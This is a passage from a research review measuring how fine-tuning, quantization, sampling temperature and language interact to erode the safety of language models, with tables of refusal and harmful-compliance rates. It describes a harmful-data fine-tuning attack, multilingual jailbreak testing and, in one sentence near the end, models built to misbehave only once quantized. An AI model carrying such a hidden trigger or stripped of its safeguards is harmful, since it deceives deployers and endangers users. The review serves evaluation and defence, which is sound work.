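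### Fewer refusals, but not always more flagged answers

Refusals fell in all four languages, and the drop varied less between languages than the rise in flagged answers did. The last column below assumes that the guard never flagged a refusal.

| Language | Refusals, before → after | Flagged, before → after | Flagged share of answers that didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1% → 65.8% | 6.9% → 7.8% | 24% → 23% |
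| Korean | 59.8% → 49.5% | 5.2% → 17.9% | 13% → 35% |
| Chinese | 66.3% → 58.2% | 8.6% → 13.0% | 26% → 31% |
| Swahili | 50.9% → 41.6% | 6.2% → 6.5% | 13% → 11% |

Refusal rates alone show little interaction between fine-tuning and language. Fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate by 5.0 points more in Korean than in English, but a rough interval for that difference includes zero. In log-odds, the difference is only 0.17.

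Most of the interaction comes from what the model wrote when it didn't refuse. If the flagged share of those Korean answers had stayed at 13%, the drop in refusals would have added only 1.3 points to the flagged rate. The other 11.4 points come from that share rising to 35%. The fine-tuned model may have given more harmful help, or written clearer and more direct answers that were easier to recognise as harmful. Fewer of its Korean answers also reached the 256-token limit (8% for one seed, compared with 34% for the original model). But when the team regenerated the cut-off answers with a higher limit, the flagged rate rose by 13.2 points, slightly more than before.

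A measurement inside the model fits this interpretation. Fine-tuning moved Korean and English prompts almost exactly the same distance along the direction linked to refusal. That could explain why refusals fell by fairly similar amounts, but not why the remaining Korean answers became so much worse. Nikkumbh and colleagues treat this measurement as exploratory and don't claim it identifies a mechanism.

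The guard's errors may explain the Swahili result. In Swahili, the guard agreed with the team's own labels less often than the 80% they required. The team also took the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, translated them into English and judged them again. The flagged rate was 17.9% for the original model and averaged 26.6% after fine-tuning, a rise of 8.7 points, close to the 9.3-point fall in refusals. Nobody checked the translations, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the Swahili result is still poor evidence that refusals can fall in a language without the model becoming less safe in it.

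### What the interaction depends on

The team scaled the fine-tuning update to see how the damage grew. They also built two random updates as large as the real one. The results are from one seed and show the change in points from the original model.

| Update | English | Korean | Contrast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter strength | −1.4 | +3.8 | +5.2 (1.4 to 9.3) |
| Half strength | −1.4 | +5.5 | +6.9 (2.7 to 11.3) |
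| Three-quarter strength | +1.0 | +9.3 | +8.2 (2.7 to 13.7) |
| Full strength | 0.0 | +14.1 | +14.1 (8.6 to 19.6) |
| Random, first draw | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 (−1.4 to 2.7) |
| Random, second draw | −1.4 | −0.3 | +1.0 (−1.7 to 3.8) |

The interaction grows with the dose and shows no sign of a threshold. The random updates had no detectable effect, so the direction of the weight changes matters, not just their size. This resembles Kaya's result for rounding errors.

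Poor Korean training data does not seem to explain the high flagged rate in Korean. Although 7 of 30 Korean examples failed a spot check, the rate still reached 18.2% to 18.6% when the team replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones. Training on 600 English examples alone raised the Korean rate by 8.0 points, 7.6 points more than the rise in English (3.7 to 11.7). A developer who trains and tests only in English can therefore weaken the model's safety in Korean and miss most of the damage.

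The contrast also depends on the kind of training. After the team trained the model to summarise news articles, its summaries improved, but flagged answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. The contrast with English was only 3.6 points (0.3 to 7.0), and the interval just included zero after the team regenerated the cut-off answers. In the main experiment, the contrast also varied with the number of passes through the data, from about 10 points with six passes to about 16 with one and a half, though each figure comes from one run.

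The two repairs lowered the flagged rates without removing the interaction. SafeGrad, which adjusts the training steps to preserve some of the original model's refusals, reduced the average rate to 9.5% in Korean and 4.0% in English. The contrast was still 7.3 points because English had become safer than in the original model. Adding five copies of 47 such refusals to the training data gave 6.2% in Korean and 3.1% in English, a contrast of 4.8 points. That model was nearly as safe as the original in Korean and safer in English, so an interaction is not always a reason to reject a model. However, it refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6%.

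### Damage that spreads without compounding

Fine-tuning damage can spread from one language to others without any interaction between fine-tuning and language. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained two models on just 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. This was a deliberate attack, unlike the benign fine-tuning of Tiny Aya. The table shows harmful compliance before and after English-only training, with each language's contrast with English in points.

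| Test language | Qwen-2-7B | Contrast | Llama-3.1-8B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% → 50.8% | | 1.3% → 60.0% | |
| Italian | 6.1% → 50.2% | −6.7 | 1.0% → 58.4% | −1.3 |
| Chinese | 0.0% → 48.6% | −2.2 | 0.0% → 59.7% | +1.0 |
| Arabic | 3.4% → 42.5% | −11.7 | 0.3% → 55.2% | −3.8 |
| Bengali | 9.0% → 40.0% | −19.8 | 9.5% → 57.4% | −10.8 |

The attack removed most of the protection in every language, but seven of the eight contrasts are negative. Both models were less safe in Bengali than in English before the attack, but complied with harmful requests less often in Bengali after it. Some of this lower compliance may be due to lost ability, because Qwen's score on a Bengali knowledge test fell from 50.5 to 42.0 after the attack while its English score rose slightly.

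Ratios are nearly useless here because Llama's baseline compliance in Arabic was 0.3%, or about one request. Compliance rose 184-fold in Arabic, compared with 46-fold in English, which would otherwise suggest strong compounding.

Poppi and colleagues explain the spread by showing that different languages rely on many of the same weights. They ranked the weights by how much each one's change during the attack affected the model's harmful answers, then picked out the ones in the top 20% for every language they examined. Copying only these weights from the attacked Qwen model into the original raised compliance from 0% to 31.7% in English and from 9.0% to 29.8% in Bengali. When they froze these weights and repeated the attack, other weights produced similar damage.

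Shared weights explain why training in English affects safety in Korean, but not why the effect would be larger in Korean, since damage to a fully shared safeguard should appear in both languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* suggests that harmful prompts in some languages may start closer to the point where refusal fails, which could explain a larger effect in Korean. But this explanation is incomplete because Tiny Aya's Korean result came mostly from answers that weren't refusals.

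### A "compounding effect" without a factorial test

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, a February 2026 study, uses "compounding" in a different sense. It trained three models on about 28,000 answers by OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in ten languages, to teach them its refusals. Average harmful compliance instead rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B. The rise in Llama-3-8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was within the noise.

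The study proposes that three causes compounded. Some of o1-mini's refusals discussed the dangerous topic at length, the training may have amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses, and the models may have forgotten some of their earlier safety training. This is plausible, but the study tested only the first cause. Training on simple refusals alone cut compliance to 5.9% in Llama, 12.0% in Gemma and 4.0% in Qwen, so the longer refusals probably did harm, although removing them also made the dataset smaller. To show that the causes compound, the study would have had to vary at least two of them separately and together.

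Readers can still use its results to look for an interaction between training and language. The table compares three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) with three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Contrast in points | Ratio of ratios | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.6% → 9.2% | 20.2% → 20.4% | −0.4 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
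| Gemma-2-2B | 2.9% → 16.9% | 7.2% → 25.3% | +4.1 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.4% | 8.0% → 14.1% | +4.4 | 1.08 | +0.13 |

Gemma's losses compound when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as ratios or log-odds. Qwen's losses are slightly larger than predicted on all three scales, but in Swahili and Javanese its harmful answers increased as its unintelligible or irrelevant ones decreased. Some of its apparent loss of safety may therefore reflect a better command of those languages.

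### How far does the Korean result generalise?

Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. According to the guard, the contrast was even larger, at 20.8 points (15.1 to 26.3). Flagged answers in Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. But the share of answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose, by 13.1 points in Korean and 2.8 in English. Subtracting that 10.3-point difference would about halve the contrast. The human readers also disagreed. The author who had read the Tiny Aya answers marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 of 150 after. One outside reader found a rise that was not significant, and the other two found significant rises on about 50 prompts. An interaction in Granite is likely, but its size is unknown.

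In Tiny Aya, flagged answers rose by 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, all of which were absent from the training data. None of these rises was distinguishable from the Korean one. In Chinese, which was in the training data, flagged answers rose by 4.4 points. A language's presence in the training data therefore predicts the rise no better than the amount of text available in that language. Nobody has checked the guard against human labels in Thai, Javanese or Vietnamese, so even the order of these languages is provisional.

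*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned the Tiny Aya family on harmful English text and found that misbehaviour spread unevenly to all eight languages tested. It spread more strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped more with a shared direction linked to misbehaviour. If the same holds for benign fine-tuning, which nobody has shown, researchers could use this overlap to predict which languages are most at risk before testing them all.

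The sign of the interaction varies across other models. In one small model, the contrasts calculated earlier from Hawkins and colleagues' rates ranged from 21 points below the additive prediction to 18 points above it, depending on the language and adapter strength. The evidence supports the narrow claim that benign fine-tuning did more harm in Korean than in English in Tiny Aya and probably in Granite. It doesn't support a general rule that the two effects compound, or a fixed correction that a developer could add to an English test result.

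## Does compression make the other losses worse?

Compression seems to worsen the safety loss from a change of language. In one study, 4-bit copies of three models lost more safety in Korean and Arabic than in English in all twelve comparisons. There is little sign that compression compounds with a high sampling temperature. The evidence on fine-tuning is too limited to say, because most studies don't test all four combinations (neither change, each alone, and both).

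### Compression and sampling temperature

A higher sampling temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested whether this adds to the damage from compression. They compared nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They completed 161 of the 162 combinations, and a panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies, 2,000 per combination. Almost every pairing of a compressed copy with a temperature above zero therefore has all four cells (neither change, each change alone, and both together).

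Compression to 4 bits left harmful compliance unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before compression. Its compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Prasad and Pal summarise the interaction between compression and temperature using a Compound Degradation Index, which ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. They call the interaction largely sub-additive and conclude that the two changes don't systematically compound. But their abstract gives no formula for the index, no rates for the separate cells and no intervals. The index may be the interaction contrast (temperature's effect on the compressed copy minus its effect on the original) written as a fraction. If so, the range is −19.5 to +4.5 percentage points. A value of −19.5 would mean that temperature had a large effect on at least one of the two models, changing its compliance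 by at least 9.75 points.

If the index is the contrast, its highest value could easily be noise. With 2,000 independent replies per cell and compliance near 20%, the contrast has a standard error of 1.8 points. Nine models, two compressed precisions and five temperatures above zero give about 90 contrasts. Even if every true contrast were zero, the largest of 90 independent estimates would be about +4.4 points on average. The lowest value, −19.5, is much too far from zero to be noise of this kind.

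However, seven of the nine models had no loss from compression, so they can't be used to test whether temperature makes that loss worse. SmolLM3-3B is the informative case, but the abstract doesn't give its index. Suppose temperature alone raised that model's compliance from 18.5% to 23.5%. If the losses merely added, the 4-bit copy's compliance at high temperature would be 41.0%, but the published range would allow anything from 21.5% to 45.5%.

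Average compliance also misses unstable decisions, which Prasad and Pal consider the larger risk. Their measure of instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1. Two models could each comply with 20% of harmful requests on average but differ in stability. If one always complies with the same fifth of the requests, a user who sends every request five times still gets answers to only 20%. If the other complies with each request a fifth of the time, the same user gets answers to 67%. If compression turned the first kind of model into the second, the contrast in average compliance would be zero.

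It is unclear whether a higher temperature usually weakens safety. Fraser and colleagues found higher average harmfulness at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in all their Llama-based models, but no discernible effect in the Mistral-based ones. Larsen found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, and suggests that the text may have become less coherent. Compression can also make text less coherent, so a test that combines compression with a higher temperature needs a separate label for incoherent replies.

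*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports a similar result for accuracy. At every level of quantization, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at high temperature and no robust model lost more than 12 points. Quantization therefore didn't change which models were fragile, but this is a coarse test. A model that lost 2 points at 8 bits and 12 points at 3 bits would still count as robust despite a 10-point interaction.

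Older results suggest that interactions with sampling can differ in sign between models. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested random edits to prompts, such as deleting characters. It found that adding these edits to random sampling mostly made attacks less successful, but that deleting characters made them more successful against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

### Compression and language

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five quantization methods. They sent each version the harmful requests from MultiJail in English, Korean and Arabic, using three random seeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled the replies, with a separate "invalid" label for unrelated or nonsensical text. They conclude that the loss of safety is "especially pronounced in non-English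 settings".

Their table has all four cells for every copy but no contrasts, so we calculated the contrasts. The rates below are the shares of replies that were not safe, at full precision and then at 4 bits. In the last two columns, the first figure compares Korean with English and the second Arabic with English.

| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic | Contrast in points | Ratio of ratios |
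|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 7.1% → 6.6% | 49.1% → 56.1% | 42.9% → 44.2% | +7.5, +1.9 | 1.23, 1.12 |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | 7.1% → 6.3% | 49.1% → 54.7% | 42.9% → 44.0% | +6.3, +1.9 | 1.24, 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 16.7% → 21.3% | 84.8% → 93.1% | 68.1% → 84.7% | +3.8, +12.0 | 0.86, 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 16.7% → 19.4% | 84.8% → 90.4% | 68.1% → 75.3% | +3.0, +4.6 | 0.92, 0.95 |
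| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 12.9% → 13.0% | 18.7% → 25.5% | 18.6% → 27.7% | +6.7, +9.0 | 1.35, 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 12.9% → 12.3% | 18.7% → 19.8% | 18.6% → 22.4% | +1.7, +4.4 | 1.11, 1.27 |

All twelve contrasts are positive in both points and log-odds, with log-odds values ranging from 0.13 to 0.65. Only the ratios for Llama give a different result.

Llama's ratios are a poor reason to reject the claim. GPTQ multiplied Llama's rate of unsafe or invalid replies in English by 1.27. In Korean the rate was already 84.8% before compression, so it could have grown by a factor of at most 1.18, and this measure could not have shown compounding. Counting safe replies instead gives the opposite result, since GPTQ preserved 95% of them in English but only 45% in Korean and 48% in Arabic.

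The individual contrasts are less certain than their agreement suggests. Each cell appears to contain 945 replies, three to each of 315 requests, so the replies aren't independent. If we count each request once and treat the four cells as separate samples, the standard errors are between 4.0 and 4.7 points. Only two of the twelve 95% intervals then exclude zero, both for GPTQ copies in Arabic (3.0 to 20.9 for Llama and 0.6 to 17.4 for Qwen). Every cell used the same requests, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals.

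The twelve results also share baselines and requests, so they are not independent. Still, the pattern appears in all three models. Averaged over both methods and both languages, the contrast is 4.4 points for Gemma, 5.8 for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen.

The study's 8-bit copies serve as a control. One, a Gemma copy made with SmoothQuant, produced only invalid or irrelevant text. The other eight give sixteen contrasts that range from −1.5 to +4.3 points and average +1.2, compared with an average of +5.2 at 4 bits. The interaction is larger where the rounding is coarser, as we would expect if rounding caused it.

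### Is the extra loss really a loss of safety?

A fall in the share of safe replies can mean more harmful answers or more nonsense, and automatic classifiers do not always distinguish the two. On two English benchmarks, they gave the broken Gemma copy an attack success rate of 100%, although its replies were meaningless. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded it from their later analysis.

The largest contrast in the table, +12.0 points, may have a similar problem. It comes from the GPTQ copy of Llama, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, slightly below the broken Gemma copy's score. The Llama copy's harmful rate on one English benchmark barely changed (6.1% to 6.7%), so it was not broken in every respect. But with this much damage, it may have lost much of its Arabic.

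Qwen's GPTQ copy is better evidence because its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 80.4% to 78.1%. Its contrasts are still 6.7 points in Korean and 9.0 in Arabic. But the questions were in English, so we can't tell from them whether the copy became worse at Korean or Arabic.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists label replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 1,067 English questions. The share of safe replies was 11.8 percentage points lower in a 2-bit copy than at full precision. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 of those points and garbled or repetitive replies for 5.6. Counting every reply that wasn't labelled safe as harmful would therefore have nearly doubled the apparent rise in harmful replies.

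Kharinaev and colleagues also used XSafety, a benchmark that exists in several languages, but they give one figure per copy rather than one per language, so their results can't test the interaction. They do give a reason not to assume that Al Hakim and colleagues' findings apply to other compression methods, because which method did less harm to safety depended on the model. At 4 bits, QUIK left Llama's safety on the 1,067 questions almost unchanged (+0.2 points) but lowered Mistral's by 8.4 points, while AWQ lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7.

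The direction of the effect may not be universal either. In Tiny Aya, before any fine-tuning, loading the model in 4 bits increased flagged answers less in Korean than in English, though the difference was small enough to be noise. All six of Kaya's contrasts for reworded English requests had intervals that included zero, and three of those intervals also included +5.2, the average in Al Hakim and colleagues' study, so changes of wording within English give no clear precedent.

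A project on Manifund, a site where small research projects seek funding, plans a more direct test. It would compare 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in ten languages, using MultiJail to measure safety and Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, to measure ability. Belebele would provide a control that the English questions can't, because it would measure ability in each language. The project had listed no results as of August 2026, and its plan does not include fine-tuning.

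### Compression and fine-tuning

Researchers have long studied fine-tuning and quantization side by side without measuring their interaction. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (2024) found that fine-tuning generally made jailbreaks more successful, while the effect of quantization varied. According to Al Hakim and colleagues' summary, heavy quantization made models more vulnerable, but moderate quantization sometimes made them more resistant. We can't predict from these separate effects what quantization does to a fine-tuned model.

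*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) provides two of the four cells. Le fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ-quantized copy of it on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. When the ordinary examples were dialogue summaries, the full-precision model complied with 89.42% of harmful requests and the quantized one with 83.65%. The percentages fit a benchmark of 520 requests, so the difference would be 30 requests. A rough 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 9.9 percentage points, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

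The results leave out both models' rates before fine-tuning, so we can't calculate the contrast, but we can bound it. The contrast is −5.8 points minus the effect of quantization on the original model. Quantization can't lower compliance below zero, so the contrast must be negative unless the original model complied with more than 5.8% of requests. It probably complied with fewer, since *Q-realign* reports a harmful score of only 3.07% on AdvBench for the same model even after fine-tuning on clean data.

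Le's result is therefore probably sub-additive in percentage points. Whether it is sub-additive or super-additive in ratios or log-odds is unknown, because on those scales a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the original model would be a large effect. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary deployment, because the training data contained harmful examples, the final rates were close to the ceiling, and Le quantized the model before training the adapter, which reverses the usual order.

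This result conflicts with the study's motivation. Le cites an expanded version of Kharinaev and colleagues' work, in which methods that combine training with quantization produced particularly unsafe models, sometimes less safe than uncensored ones. But those models' poor safety doesn't show that training and quantization reinforce each other, since the training may have caused all the damage. Testing for reinforcement requires a comparison with the same training at full precision, which produced a less safe model in Le's experiment.

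Fraser and colleagues came close to separating the effects of compression and fine-tuning by keeping compression fixed and varying the training data. They trained 4-bit models on new data and, separately, on data the models had generated themselves. Training on self-generated data involves the same steps, including quantization and the adapter, but teaches the model almost nothing new. It damaged safety far less, which suggests that the new content causes most of the loss. However, they trained no models at full precision, so the experiment can't show whether the new content would have done less damage without compression.

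The 4-bit test of Tiny Aya measured the model with neither benign fine-tuning nor compression, with each alone, and with both. The estimated interactions are small, have opposite signs in English and Korean, and are too uncertain to show whether compression makes the loss from fine-tuning larger or smaller.

### When quantization repairs refusal

Some methods make a fine-tuned model safer as they compress it, so compression need not add to the damage from fine-tuning. But these methods do more than round the weights, so we can't infer from their results how ordinary quantization would affect the model's safety.

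*Q-realign* is the clearest example. It builds on the finding that fine-tuning brings a model's internal activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together. The method has three steps:

1. In the original model, train a simple classifier at each layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. Begin compressing the fine-tuned model to 8 bits with a method that has adjustable settings for how it scales and clips the numbers.
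3. Choose those settings so that activations for harmless requests stay close to what they were, while activations for harmful requests move away from the harmless side.

Ordinary quantization is designed only to preserve activations, so the added safety goal in step 3 makes this procedure closer to a small amount of safety training. The table shows the harmful scores of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with different shares of harmful examples mixed in.

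| Harmful share of training data | Fine-tuned, not quantized | After *Q-realign* | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.07% | 0.77% | −2.3 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 40.38% | 7.88% | −32.5 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44.23% | 8.65% | −35.6 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 48.08% | 9.96% | −38.1 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 50.96% | 10.97% | −40.0 | 0.22 |

The size of the interaction between the repair and the harmful data depends on the scale used. In points, the contrast between the first two rows is −30.2, so the repair appears to work far better on a badly damaged model. In ratios, the repair removes 75% to 80% of the harmful replies in every row, so a developer could reasonably say that it works about equally well at any level of damage.

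The main tables compare the repaired 8-bit model with fine-tuned models that were not quantized. Separating the effect of the safety goal from that of rounding would also require an ordinary 8-bit copy of the same fine-tuned model. I suspect the safety goal accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because ordinary 8-bit copies in Al Hakim and colleagues' study changed scores on English safety tests by at most 2.7 points, apart from the broken Gemma copy. However, those models had not been fine-tuned. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed (47.97% to 47.23% in the second row), but that doesn't show whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests.

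Al Hakim and colleagues tried a different repair, keeping the 60% of weights that seemed most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and reducing the others to 4. In Llama, safe replies in Korean rose to 66.1%, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary AWQ copy and 15.2% for the original model. In English they rose from 83.3% in the original to 90.3%. The contrast for Korean, its loss minus the English loss, is +3.0 points with ordinary AWQ but −43.9 with this version. Keeping original weights can limit damage, but it can't by itself make a copy safer than the original. Rounding the other 40%, or another part of the procedure, must have made the model much more cautious in Korean. Testing it on harmless Korean requests would show whether it had started to refuse those too.

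Other repairs add explicit safety training. *Q-resafe* (2025) uses the original model to create a dataset for restoring safety, then adjusts only the most important weights of the quantized copy. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) is also designed to preserve safety during compression.

*Q-resafe* also found that safety declined even when the sample text used during quantization was harmless, and fell dramatically when it contained harmful examples. This makes compression harder to separate from fine-tuning, because some quantization methods also learn from data. A study that uses different sample text for the original and fine-tuned models could therefore create an interaction unrelated to fine-tuning. Each model should be quantized with the same text, or with the same mix of texts.

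Attackers can build models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after they are quantized. This proves that strong interactions are possible, but not that they are common.

### All three changes together

The 4-bit test of Tiny Aya is the only experiment found so far that crosses compression, fine-tuning and a change of language. It used one small model and two languages. Developers usually quantize the fine-tuned model itself, but this test did not, and nobody appears to have published results for all eight combinations using the usual method. The team behind the Tajik school chatbot used that method, and would need to test the compressed, fine-tuned model in Tajik to know how often it refuses.
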